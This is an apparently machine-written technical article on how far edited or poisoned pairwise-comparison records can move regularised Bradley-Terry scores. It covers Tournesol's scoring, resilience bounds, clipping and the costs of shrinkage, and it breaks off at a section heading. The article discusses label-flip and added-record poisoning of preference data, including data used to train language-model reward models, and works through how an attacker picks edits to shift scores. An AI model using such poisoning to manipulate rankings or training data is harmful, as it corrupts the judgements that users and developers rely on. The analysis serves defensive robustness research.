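# How far edited or poisoned data can move regularised preference scores

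## What is a regularised preference score, and what can an attacker change?

A preference score estimates how good people judge an item to be, using records of how they compared it with other items. The items may be chess players, job candidates, videos or answers written by a language model. Ratings are often based on comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give one thing a mark on its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list sport, psychology and voting among the uses, along with newer uses in leaderboards of language models and in the reward models that developers fit to human judgements and then use in training.

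Anyone who can alter the records can alter the scores, and security researchers call this data poisoning when it is done on purpose. A regularised score is pulled towards a default value, usually zero, by the estimation method. The strength of this pull limits how far an altered record can move the score.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose that raters have compared three videos eighteen times, with these results:

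| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 9 | 1 |

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, gives each item a score u. The probability that a beats b is 1/(1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b))), which depends only on the margin u_a − u_b. The odds of a win are the exponential of the margin, so odds of 3 to 1 for A over B mean a margin of ln 3, about 1.10. B leads C by the same margin, so A leads C by 2.20, which gives odds of 9 to 1, as the last row of the table shows.

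These numbers fit exactly because they were chosen as a convenient example. Real tables rarely do, so statisticians usually use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all margins unchanged, so they commonly make the scores sum to zero, which here gives 1.10, 0 and −1.10.

The model assumes that one scale fits all the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real data may violate this assumption. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, all by the same odds, the fit would return three equal scores and lose the pattern. So an estimate can be very hard to disturb and still describe people's preferences poorly.

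### Why an unbeaten item needs a prior

A worse problem with maximum likelihood is that it gives an infinite score to any item that wins all its comparisons, because a higher score always makes the item's record a little more probable. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the simplest case, in which one player beats another five times in a row. If p is the probability of a win, the likelihood is p⁵, which is largest at p = 1. That probability requires an infinite gap between the players' scores, which five games hardly justify.

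Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite maximum likelihood scores exist exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A new video that has won both of its only two comparisons violates this condition.

The Bayesian remedy is to assume a prior distribution for the scores before looking at the data. The standard choice is a Gaussian prior, under which each score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable set of scores given both the prior and the data. Very large scores are improbable under the prior, so beyond some point, increasing a score lowers the prior probability by a larger factor than it raises the likelihood.

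*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) gives reasons to use a Gaussian prior centred on zero. It tests several priors against four requirements for a fair rating system. The prior should stay the same if two teams are swapped, stay the same if wins and losses are swapped, be a genuine probability distribution, and stay the same for the remaining teams if one is deleted. Independent Gaussians on the scores meet all four. A completely flat prior is not a genuine probability distribution, and its most probable scores are the maximum likelihood scores, which can be infinite.

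### Graded comparisons and the function Φ

A plain win or loss doesn't record how strongly someone preferred the winner. Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, collects graded answers. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the platform that computed scores with the binary Bradley-Terry loss. With that loss, a contributor who judged two videos exactly equal had no effect on either score, even though this judgement is evidence that the scores should be close together.

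Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, dealt with this by defining a whole family of models. Write θ_a for the score of item a, m = θ_a − θ_b for the margin, and r_ab for the comparison, a number between −r_max and r_max. In a generalised Bradley-Terry (GBT) model, the probability of r_ab is proportional to

f(r_ab) · exp(r_ab · m).

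The function f is the root law. When the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1, so f is the distribution of comparisons between equally good items. Describing how people would compare two such items therefore specifies the whole model. A natural choice is an f that is symmetric around zero, so that neither item has an advantage from being listed first.

To turn the product into a probability one must divide by its integral over all possible r. The logarithm of this integral is

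Φ(m) = log ∫ f(r) · exp(r·m) dr,

with a sum in place of the integral if r takes only separate values. Most of what follows about the behaviour of the scores depends on Φ and its derivatives. Differentiating once gives the integral of r·f(r)·exp(r·m) divided by the integral of f(r)·exp(r·m), which is the average of r under the model. So Φ'(m) is the expected comparison at margin m. A second differentiation gives the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, so Φ''(m) is the variance of the comparison. A variance is positive here, and hence Φ' always rises with the margin. If comparisons are bounded, it approaches r_max for very large margins without ever getting there.

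Two members of the family matter most. For binary comparisons, f puts probability ½ on each of +1 and −1, and

Φ(m) = log cosh m, with Φ'(m) = tanh m.

For continuous comparisons on [−1, 1] with a uniform root law,

Φ(m) = log(sinh m / m), with Φ'(m) = coth m − 1/m.

Both have r_max = 1, but they respond to a margin quite differently:

| Margin m | Binary: mean | Binary: variance | Uniform: mean | Uniform: variance |
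|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

At a margin of 3, the binary outcome is nearly certain, so another win for the leader adds almost no information, whereas a graded comparison can still vary. Tournesol now uses the uniform version. Its contributors choose one of 21 values from −10 to 10, which the software divides by 10.

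### The loss and its single minimum

Taking the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, and dropping constants, gives the loss that the MAP estimate minimises:

L(θ) = Σ_a θ_a²/(2σ²) + Σ_{a,b} [Φ(θ_a − θ_b) − r_ab(θ_a − θ_b)].

The first sum is the prior, which penalises every score for its distance from zero, more steeply when σ² is small. The second sum measures the misfit to the data and has one term for each unordered pair with a comparison. (Fageot and colleagues index pairs in both orders, but the derivatives in their proofs take each pair once.) Taken alone, the term for a pair is smallest where Φ'(θ_a − θ_b) = r_ab, that is, where the expected comparison equals the recorded one. When the recorded comparison is at the extreme, r_ab = r_max, no finite margin achieves this, which is the same problem as with unbeaten items.

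Setting the derivative of L with respect to θ_a to zero shows how the two parts settle:

θ_a = σ² · Σ_b [r_ab − Φ'(θ_a − θ_b)].

An item's score is the prior variance, σ², times the total amount by which its comparison results exceed their expected values. The observed and expected results are each at most r_max in size, so no score can exceed 2·r_max·σ² times the number of items it was compared with. An item with no comparisons scores exactly zero. Each comparison contributes equal and opposite amounts to the scores of its two items, so all the scores add up to zero without any separate rule.

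In Glickman's example of five straight wins, this equation with binary comparisons and σ² = 1 gives a margin of about 1.32 and a 93% chance, approximately, that the winner also wins a sixth game, instead of an infinite margin and a certain win. The example needs five records for one pair, but the original GBT paper allows only one. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by giving each record its own term in the sum.

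The regularised objective has exactly one minimum. Since Φ'' is positive, each data term is convex, curving upwards in directions that change its margin and staying constant in directions that don't. The prior adds curvature 1/σ² in every direction, so the total curvature is at least 1/σ² everywhere, which guarantees a single minimum. Without the prior, there may be many minima, because shifting all the scores together changes no margin, or none, because raising an unbeaten item's score always lowers the objective. Uniqueness matters because the distance that tampering moves the estimate is well defined only if each dataset has one estimate.

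### Sign and scale

A positive r_ab favours a, because exp(r_ab(θ_a − θ_b)) in the likelihood gives more weight to positive comparisons when a has the higher score. One sentence in the original GBT paper reverses this, but the paper's formulas and theorems all require a positive value to favour a. The mistake may come from Tournesol's own practice. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), which documents the platform's scoring software, uses negative values for a preference for the first video and flips the sign in the loss to match.

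Scale is the easier thing to get wrong. With r = ±1, the probability that a wins is e^m/(e^m + e^(−m)), which equals

1/(1 + exp(−2(θ_a − θ_b))).

The usual Bradley-Terry formula has no factor of 2. Fageot and colleagues give the usual formula at this point, but it does not follow from their root law. Because of this factor, GBT scores are half the usual logistic scores, and the three videos in the first table score 0.55, 0 and −0.55 under maximum likelihood. A prior variance of σ² on the GBT scale likewise becomes 4σ² on the logistic scale, so a penalty λΣu² in standard regression software gives the same estimate only if λ = 1/(8σ²).

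To interpret such numbers, Glickman imagines that each item has also played a phantom opponent whose score is fixed at zero, with equal fractions of a win and a loss. Near zero, this has almost the same effect as the Gaussian prior. After conversion to the GBT scale, σ² = 1 corresponds to half a win and half a loss against the phantom, and Tournesol's setting of σ² = 50 corresponds to a hundredth of each. Far from zero, the two effects differ because the Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the score, while the phantom's grows only in proportion to it.

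### Three kinds of edit

An edit changes, adds or removes one record. Changing r_ab to a new value r' adds −(r' − r_ab)(θ_a − θ_b) to the loss, which is linear in θ and so leaves the curvature unchanged. Adding or removing a record adds or removes a whole term of the loss, along with that term's curvature.

Changing a comparison's value counts as one edit, however large the change, so moving it from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as reversing it from −1 to 1. Writing "a over b by 0.5" as "b over a by −0.5" is not an edit, since both describe the same record. Replacing a comparison of A and B with one of A and C takes two edits, a removal and an addition. The distance between two datasets is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other.

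An attacker can also predict which way the scores will move. Fageot and colleagues prove that raising r_ab always raises θ_a, whatever the other records contain. Adding a record raises θ_a if the new value is above the expected comparison, Φ'(θ_a − θ_b), lowers it if the value is below, and changes no scores if the two are equal. A binary record can never equal the expected comparison, so every added win or loss shifts the scores at least slightly.

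An edit has the same effect on a score whatever its motive, but motive and access determine how many records change and which ones. Misclicks occur more or less at random. Fageot and colleagues call them "extremely common" in online applications, and honest raters also err because the question is hard or they lack the expertise. Such errors partly cancel, and few affect the records on which a score most depends.

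A dishonest rater controls only their own records, but can choose which pairs to compare and give the most extreme answer each time. Hoang and colleagues assume that any participant in a scoring system may be malicious, corrupted or hacked, and an open platform also has to deal with fake accounts. A dishonest rater would most naturally attack by adding records.

An attacker with access to a stored dataset can look through all of it before choosing which labels to reverse. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can reverse labels in a fixed collection of human preferences, already gathered for training a language model, but cannot create new pairs. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let this attacker reverse any K of the N stored comparisons. The defender knows an upper limit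 on K but has no clean copy to check against. Because the attacker can pick the K reversals that do the most damage, the worst case is a much more realistic guide here than it is for misclicks.

Deleting data requires the same kind of access, but it need not be hostile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests leaderboards by searching for a small fraction of votes whose removal changes which models rank highest when the Bradley-Terry scores are refitted.

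## How far can one edited comparison move the scores?

The effect of an edit on the scores has a ceiling that depends on only two numbers, r_max and σ². Fageot and colleagues proved that when two datasets are k edits apart, their MAP estimates θ and θ' satisfy

‖θ − θ'‖ ≤ 4√2 · r_max · σ² · k.

The bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. With r_max = 1 and σ² = 1, one edit moves the scores by at most about 5.66. This is Theorem 3 of their paper, and they call an estimator with such a limit Lipschitz-resilient. The limit doesn't depend on the number of items or comparisons, so it is the same for a site with two million videos as for a site with two. A slightly more careful proof halves the constant.

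### Why the movement has a limit

At the minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction. Editing a comparison changes the slope there, so the minimum moves until the curvature offsets that change. If the change in slope is never too large and the curvature is never too small, the minimum can move only a short distance.

Start with the curvature, which is at least 1/σ² in every direction because of the prior. Writing ∇L for the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each score, this means that any two sets of scores x and y satisfy

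(∇L(x) − ∇L(y)) · (x − y) ≥ ‖x − y‖² / σ².

Mathematicians call this property strong convexity. The left side is at most ‖∇L(x) − ∇L(y)‖ times ‖x − y‖, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so dividing by ‖x − y‖ gives

‖x − y‖ ≤ σ² · ‖∇L(x) − ∇L(y)‖.

Distance is at most the difference in gradient divided by the curvature.

Now the tilt. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_a is

θ_a/σ² + Σ_b [Φ'(θ_a − θ_b) − r_ab],

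so a record about a and b enters only the derivatives for a and b. If m is the margin θ_a − θ_b at the point where we take the derivative, an edit changes the derivative for a as follows, and the derivative for b by the same amount with the opposite sign:

| Edit | Change in the derivative for a |
|---|---|
| Change r_ab to r' | r_ab − r' |
| Add a comparison r' | Φ'(m) − r' |
| Remove r_ab | r_ab − Φ'(m) |

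Comparisons and the expected comparison Φ'(m) both lie between −r_max and r_max, so each entry is at most 2·r_max in size. Two coordinates each change by at most this much, so the gradient changes by at most √(2 · (2r_max)²) = 2√2 · r_max.

To combine the two facts, let θ be the minimum before the edit and θ' the minimum after it. The old loss has zero gradient at θ. The new loss has zero gradient at θ', so whatever gradient the old loss has at θ' comes entirely from the edit, and its length is at most 2√2 · r_max. Setting x = θ' and y = θ in the distance inequality gives

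‖θ' − θ‖ ≤ 2√2 · r_max · σ².

Any k edits can be made one at a time. Each intermediate dataset is valid, so the limit for one edit applies at every step, and the scores move a total distance of at most k times that limit, or 2√2 · r_max · σ² · k.

Swapping the roles of the two losses in the argument gives a limit for a particular edit in terms of the current scores. Adding a comparison r' moves the scores by at most √2 · σ² · |r' − Φ'(m)|, where m is the current margin. Suppose comparisons are binary, σ² = 1 and a leads b by 1, so the expected comparison is 0.76. Another win for a moves the scores by at most 0.34, while a win for b could move them by up to 2.49. For two items that nobody has compared with anything, the expected comparison is zero, so one new record can move the scores by at most half the general limit. Changing a value from r to r' moves the scores by at most √2 · σ² · |r'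 − r|, so with r_max = 1, a slip from 0.1 to 0.2 can move them by at most a twentieth of the general limit.

### Where the published proof loses a factor of two

Fageot and colleagues follow the same route, but their lemma on strong convexity allows a distance of twice the gradient divided by the curvature. They start from the inequality

L(θ*) ≥ L(x) + ∇L(x) · (θ* − x) + ‖x − θ*‖² / (2σ²),

where θ* is the minimum, and then replace L(x) on the right by the smaller number L(θ*). The step is valid, but it throws away the difference L(x) − L(θ*), which is itself at least ‖x − θ*‖²/(2σ²). Keeping this difference doubles the last term and removes the factor of two. Lecture notes from Stanford University (2019) get the tighter inequality by writing the strong-convexity condition once from each of the two points and adding the results.

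The parabola x²/(2σ²), the simplest loss with curvature 1/σ², shows that the tighter version cannot be improved. The parabola's gradient at x is x/σ², and multiplying by σ² gives exactly x, the distance to the minimum. The looser lemma gives 2x. So Theorem 3 is true as stated, but its constant is twice as large as necessary.

### Reversing the only comparison between two items

How close does a real edit come to the limit? Take two items and one binary comparison, which a wins. The scores add up to zero, so call them t and −t. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

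t/σ² + tanh(2t) = 1.

Reversing the result swaps the two scores. Each moves by 2t, so together they move a Euclidean distance of 2√2 · t. When a graded comparison under the uniform root law is changed from 1 to −1, the calculation is the same, with coth(2t) − 1/(2t) in place of tanh(2t).

| σ² | Movement, binary | Movement, graded | Sharpened limit | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
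| 1 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 6.32 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
| 50 | 3.17 | 14.1 | 141 | 283 |

The sharpened limit is nearly exact when the prior is strong. At σ² = 0.1, the binary reversal moves the scores by about 83% of the limit and the graded one by about 94%. Both shares tend to 100% as σ² tends to zero. In the binary case, the equation is t = σ² · (1 − tanh(2t)). Since tanh(2t) is less than 2t, and t is less than σ², the movement is at least 1 − 2σ² times the limit, or at least 98% of it at σ² = 0.01. Because the share gets arbitrarily close to 100%, no constant below 2√2 could work for every σ².

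When the prior is weak, the limit is far higher than the actual movement in this example. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the limit grows 500-fold, while the binary movement grows about 13-fold and the graded movement about 53-fold. The proof counts only the curvature of the prior and ignores that of the comparisons, which a later section covers. This keeps the limit valid but makes it loose when the prior is weak. The limit is an upper bound and doesn't predict how far a typical edit moves the scores.

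The binary and graded columns also differ, by a factor of more than four at σ² = 50. The binary model's expected comparison approaches 1 at much smaller margins, so a win soon stops pushing the scores apart. For large σ², the graded movement is close to 2σ, while the binary movement grows only logarithmically. The graded entry in the last row uses Tournesol's settings and describes a contributor who has compared just two videos and reverses an extreme answer. Each of the two scores moves by 10, from 5 to −5 or from −5 to 5.

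Without a prior both movements are infinite, because reversing the result sends the unbeaten item's score from one infinity to the other.

### Limits for one score and for several edits

For a reader who cares about one video rather than the whole list, a tighter limit than the Euclidean one holds for each score taken alone. The movement θ' − θ equals the tilt multiplied by the inverse of a curvature matrix (the average curvature on the way from θ to θ'). This inverse has no negative entries, a fact Fageot and colleagues used to prove that raising r_ab raises θ_a. Each of its rows adds up to σ², because shifting all the scores together changes only the prior term, so no entry exceeds σ². The tilts on a and b have opposite signs, so their effects on any item subtract, and one edit moves no score by more than 2 · r_max · σ². The absolute movements of all the scores add up to at most 4 · r_max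 · σ², however many items there are.

The total for k edits also has some slack if each pair has only one record, because k edits then can't all tilt the same two coordinates. The worst arrangement is a star, in which every edit concerns item a and a different opponent. The derivative for a then changes by up to 2 · r_max · k, and the derivative for each opponent by up to 2 · r_max, which gives a limit of

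2 · r_max · σ² · √(k(k + 1)).

No other arrangement moves the scores further than the star, because the two items in an edited pair together appear at most k + 1 times in the k edited pairs. For ten edits with r_max = σ² = 1, the limit is 21.0, compared with 28.3 from simple chaining. The improvement is modest, and anyone trying to promote a single video would choose the star anyway. If the site accepts repeated records for a pair, all k reversals can involve the same two items, and the limit from simple chaining applies.

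### Why comparisons need a largest value

The proof uses r_max to limit the tilt. If a comparison can take any value, changing r_ab to r' can tilt the loss by any amount, and no choice of σ² prevents this.

Fageot and colleagues give two examples. In the Gaussian GBT model, comparisons between equally good items follow a normal distribution with some variance σ₀², and Φ'(m) = σ₀² · m. With two items and one comparison r, the winner's score is

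t = σ² · r / (1 + 2σ₀²σ²).

The score is proportional to r. For σ² = 0.1 and σ₀² = 1, it equals r/12, so a comparison of 12 gives a score of 1 and a comparison of 12,000 gives a score of 1,000. A smaller σ² reduces the score for a given r, but an attacker who can enter any number can make up for this by entering a larger one. Fageot and colleagues relate this to the well-known weakness of the ordinary average, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount.

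The Poisson model is for whole-number comparisons, such as goal differences, and has Φ(m) = λ · cosh m. Its failure is much milder. With λ = σ² = 1, comparisons of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 give the winner scores of about 1.42, 3.80 and 7.25. Each further thousandfold increase adds only about 3.45, but the score still has no upper limit, so the model is not resilient.

The same reasoning applies to every GBT model with unbounded comparisons. For two items and one record, the equation is t/σ² + Φ'(2t) = r. The left side is finite for any finite t, so a large enough r pushes t past any given value. Therefore, under a Gaussian prior, a GBT model is resilient exactly when its comparisons are bounded.

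### Is clipping enough?

A site could keep the Gaussian model and clip the data, recording any value above c as c and any value below −c as −c. Whether this works depends on the kind of edit.

When an edit changes the value of a comparison, the expected comparison Φ'(m) appears in the loss both before and after the change, so it cancels. The tilt is then the difference between two clipped numbers, and its limit is 2√2 · c · σ², the same as for a bounded model.

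When a record is added or removed, the tilt still includes the expected comparison, which clipping does not limit. In the Gaussian model, the expected comparison is σ₀² times the margin, and margins can become very large even when every recorded comparison is small.

In this example, σ² = σ₀² = c = 1, and the items form 21 tiers, with each item beating every item in the tier below by 1. When the tiers are very large, the prior hardly affects their scores, which run from 10 at the top to −10 at the bottom in steps of 1. A new item a beats one top-tier item by 1, and a new item b loses to one bottom-tier item by 1. The score equation for a is θ_a = 1 − (θ_a − 10), so θ_a = 5.5, and by symmetry θ_b = −5.5. The predicted comparison between a and b is therefore θ_a − θ_b = 11.

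Someone then adds the strongest comparison in favour of a that the site allows, which is 1. The equation becomes

θ_a = [1 − (θ_a − 10)] + [1 − (θ_a − θ_b)],

and with θ_b = −θ_a the solution is θ_a = 3. The new record favoured a as strongly as possible, and it cost a nearly half its score. The two scores together moved by a distance of 3.54, which is more than the 2.83 that a bounded model with the same c and σ² would allow. Adding more tiers makes the movement as large as one likes.

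Clipping the data is therefore enough for a fixed collection of pairs, but not for an open platform where people add records. Choosing a root law with bounded support solves this by limiting Φ' as well as the data. In a related estimation problem, *Score Attack* (2023) similarly clips the inputs and replaces part of the fitted model with a version that levels off, to limit the worst-case effect of one record.

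### What the limit assumes

The limit is deterministic, meaning it holds for every dataset, not just for most datasets or on average. The proof doesn't require the comparisons to have come from a GBT model. Even if raters lie, contradict themselves or have circular preferences, editing one more comparison moves the scores by at most 2√2 · r_max · σ².

For the same reason, the limit implies nothing about accuracy. A method that ignored the data and gave every item a score of zero would be perfectly resilient. Shrinking σ² moves the GBT estimate towards those useless scores, a drawback that the next section examines.

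The theorem requires the site to fix σ² and r_max in advance. If the site tunes σ² on the same comparisons, or rescales all the answers by the largest one it has received, an edit can also affect the scores through these choices, which the theorem doesn't cover. The prior must also have curvature everywhere. A penalty on the absolute values of the scores would pull them towards zero too, but it has no curvature away from zero, so the proof would fail.

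The theorem also concerns the exact minimum, while software stops close to it. This matters less because the distance inequality bounds the error. If the software stops when the gradient has length η, the scores lie within σ² · η of the minimum, which is 0.05 when σ² = 50 and η = 0.001.

### The same argument in learning theory and privacy

This reasoning is older than GBT models. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) studied how much removing one training example changes a learned function, to predict the function's error on new data. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible example by at most β.

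They studied methods that minimise the average loss over n examples plus a penalty of λ times the squared size of the function. They showed that removing one example moves the function by at most κs/(2λn), where s is the steepest slope of the loss and κ is the largest size of an input. For GBT scores, the slope is at most 2 · r_max. The size of an input is √2, because each comparison gives one item weight +1 and another weight −1, and λn corresponds to 1/(2σ²). Substituting these values gives a bound of 2√2 · r_max · σ², so the sharpened constant for removing a record was implicit in their work two decades before the GBT theorem.

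Bousquet and Elisseeff's error guarantees are useful when β falls in proportion to 1/n. For GBT scores, the corresponding β is 8 · r_max² · σ², which doesn't change as comparisons are added if σ² is fixed. A constant β is enough to limit an attacker, but not for these guarantees to show that the scores will predict new comparisons well.

Bousquet and Elisseeff also treat squared loss with bounded labels as stable, which is consistent with the example with the tiers because they hold a different penalty fixed. They observe that the fitted function can't do worse on the regularised objective than the zero function, so if no label exceeds B, the squared size of the function is at most B²/λ. That keeps predictions bounded as long as λ, the penalty per example, is fixed. Holding λ fixed means strengthening the total penalty as data accumulate. The example with the tiers relies on a fixed σ², which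 holds the total penalty constant, so λ shrinks and B²/λ grows as records arrive.

Privacy researchers need the same quantity for another reason. Differential privacy requires that changing one record changes the probability of any output of a randomised algorithm by a factor of at most e^ε, so an observer can infer little about that record. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, define the L2-sensitivity of a method as the largest Euclidean distance its output can move when one record changes. This is the resilience constant for k = 1, apart from small differences in what counts as a change.

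Their proof divides the greatest change in gradient by the curvature, without the extra factor of two. For losses with slope at most 1 and inputs of size at most 1, it gives a sensitivity of 2/(nΛ), where Λ is the strength of the penalty. They add random noise in proportion to this sensitivity. Like the GBT theorem, the privacy guarantee holds without assumptions about the data, and they assume independent records only when they analyse accuracy. They also handle the tuning problem by choosing the penalty with a separate private procedure, so that no record can leak through the choice.

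An estimate can be resilient without being private. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the minimiser without added noise does not satisfy differential privacy for any value of ε. It is deterministic, so even a tiny change in the output reveals that the data changed. Low sensitivity reduces the amount of noise needed for privacy, but some noise is still necessary.

Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, apply these tools to a penalised Bradley-Terry model, adding a random linear term to the loss before minimising it. As in the resilience proof, the argument uses the change in the gradient, which the noise has to hide, and the curvature from the penalty, which limits how far that change can move the scores. Cai et al. treat two datasets as neighbours if one compared pair is replaced with another, which counts as two edits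 here. Xia and Gu (2026), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the method to rank language models. They define neighbours by adding, removing or modifying the comparison of a single pair, which is exactly one edit here.

Xia and Gu's privacy condition suggests how strong a prior has to be for this purpose. They require a penalty coefficient above 1/ε on the usual logistic scale, which corresponds to a prior variance below ε/4 on the GBT scale. For ε = 1, a common level of protection, σ² would have to be under 0.25, which is in the range where the sharpened limit is close to how far an edit can actually move the scores. A prior variance of 50 would satisfy the condition only for ε above 200, where the privacy factor of e²⁰⁰ is too large to provide any protection.

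## What does the prior variance control, and what does shrinkage cost?

The limit on how far an edit can move a score is proportional to the prior variance σ², so lowering σ² restricts tampering. But it also reduces how far honest comparisons can separate good items from bad ones.

Fageot and colleagues prove that the score equation keeps the score of an item with A_a comparisons within ±2 · A_a · r_max · σ². The bound needs the full factor of 2 only for items that beat opponents scored far above them. The top-ranked item has no such opponents, so its expected comparisons are all at least zero and its score is at most A_a · r_max · σ². With r_max = 1 and σ² = 0.01, a top video with ten comparisons can't score above 0.1, however good it is. An item with no comparisons always scores zero, so it ranks above everything that people have judged worse than average.

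To see how the prior mutes true differences, take a video whose true score is 1 and which has n graded comparisons, under the uniform root law. Suppose that plentiful other data hold its opponents at zero, and that its average comparison is exactly the expected 0.313. Its estimated score then solves

θ/(nσ²) + Φ'(θ) = 0.313.

Only the product nσ² matters here, so halving the prior variance has the same effect on the estimate as losing half the comparisons. With ten comparisons, the estimate is 0.74 for σ² = 1 and 0.60 for σ² = 0.5. Halving the variance also halves the worst-case limit, while the video's score falls by only about a fifth, so the change looks worthwhile.

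The trade-off gets worse as σ² falls. Reducing σ² from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the estimate from 0.23 to 0.13, a loss of 43%. When σ² is tiny, all the scores and expected comparisons are close to zero, and an item's score is approximately σ² times the sum of its comparisons. Any further cut in σ² shrinks the effect of an edit and the true differences by the same factor, so the site gains no protection relative to the spread of the scores.

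### The prior as invented games

The phantom player gives each item ρ wins and ρ losses against an opponent whose score is fixed at zero. Glickman also describes pseudo-games, which give each item δ wins and δ losses against every other item. Both ρ and δ can be fractions.

An invented win and loss together multiply the likelihood by p(1 − p), which is largest when the two sides are equally strong. On the usual logistic scale, with a margin of d,

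log p(1 − p) ≈ −2 log 2 − d²/4

for small d, so invented games act near zero like a ridge penalty, the statistician's name for a penalty λΣu² on squared scores. For the phantom player, d is the item's own score and λ is about ρ/4. For pseudo-games, d is the margin between two items. When the scores of J items add up to zero, the squared margins add up to J · Σu², and λ is about δJ/4. A fixed δ therefore shrinks the scores more as the list grows, because each new item brings invented games against all the others. Pseudo-games also leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, so the analyst has to fix their sum, whereas the phantom player anchors every score directly.

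This view lets people judge the strength of a prior in terms of games. Suppose that A has beaten B once and we know nothing else about either. With pseudo-games, the chance that A wins again is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so an analyst who thinks that 99% is right would choose δ = 1/98. With a Gaussian prior and binary comparisons, the chance is about 58% for σ² = 0.1, 81% for σ² = 1 and 99% for σ² = 50.

Glickman tested the methods on all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, choosing each regularisation strength by ten-fold cross-validation. This involves fitting the model to nine tenths of the games, predicting the remaining tenth, repeating for each tenth, and keeping the strength that predicts best overall. This gave δ = 1.26 and ρ = 40.

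| Team | No prior | Ridge | Pseudo-games | Phantom player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 0.386 | 0.240 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| Kansas City Royals | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Colorado Rockies | −0.979 | −0.580 | −0.643 | −0.629 |

A phantom with ρ = 40 adds 80 games to the 162 that each team played. A score near zero should therefore shrink to about 162/242, or 67%, of its unregularised value, as Milwaukee's does. The estimated chance that Milwaukee beats Colorado falls from 80% to 71%.

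Adding half a season of invented games can be reasonable in baseball, because a single game is weak evidence about which team is better. On the GBT scale, ρ = 40 corresponds to σ² = 0.0125, which is 4,000 times smaller than Tournesol's setting. A sensible σ² in one application is therefore little guide to the right value in another.

### A phantom player does not give a worst-case limit

The proof of resilience needs curvature everywhere, but a phantom player adds almost none when scores are far from zero. Its pull on a score levels off at ρ, because even an item certain to beat the phantom has only ρ unexpected losses.

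This matters for a newcomer whose only comparison is a win over a very strong item. Suppose comparisons are binary and plentiful data fix the strong item's score at 5 on the GBT scale. Under a Gaussian prior with σ² = 1, the newcomer scores just under 2, and would still score below 2 if the strong item were at 50. With the corresponding phantom, ρ = ½, the newcomer scores about 5, or about 50 if the strong item is at 50, so one record can move a score by any amount. A larger ρ only delays this. With ρ = 40, it takes about 40 such wins to overcome the phantom's pull, and the score then jumps in the same way. Pseudo-games have the same weakness because their pull also levels off.

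Invented games keep scores finite and are a good way to think about the strength of a prior, but a site that wants the guarantee should use the actual quadratic penalty.

### Moving little and being right

The theorem limits how far an attack can move an estimate from the one the same method would have given on clean data. It does not limit the estimate's distance from the truth, although people often confuse the two distances when they call an estimate robust. A smaller σ² always tightens the limit, but its effect on the distance from the truth is less simple.

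The video from before has a true score of 1 and ten honest comparisons. An attacker now adds two comparisons with opponents whose scores are zero, making both as favourable as possible (+1) or both as unfavourable as possible (−1).

| σ² | Clean estimate | Two added at +1 | Two added at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.28 |

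Under both attacks, the score moves least with the strongest prior. It moves by 0.13 or 0.15, depending on the attack, when σ² = 0.1, and by 0.45 or 0.71 when σ² = 50.

The errors follow a different pattern. After the favourable attack, σ² = 1 gives the most accurate score, 0.09 from the truth, because shrinkage happens to cancel most of the promotion. After the unfavourable attack, the strongest prior gives the least accurate score, 0.92 from the truth, and the weakest prior gives the most accurate, though it is still 0.72 away. Shrinkage pulls scores towards zero, so it counteracts attacks that exaggerate how unusual an item is and reinforces attacks that make an item look average, such as those that demote a good video or promote a bad one.

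By the triangle inequality, the error after an attack is at most the error on clean data plus the movement. Lowering σ² reduces the limit on the movement, but eventually it increases the clean error by more.

### Which prior variance is most accurate on honest data?

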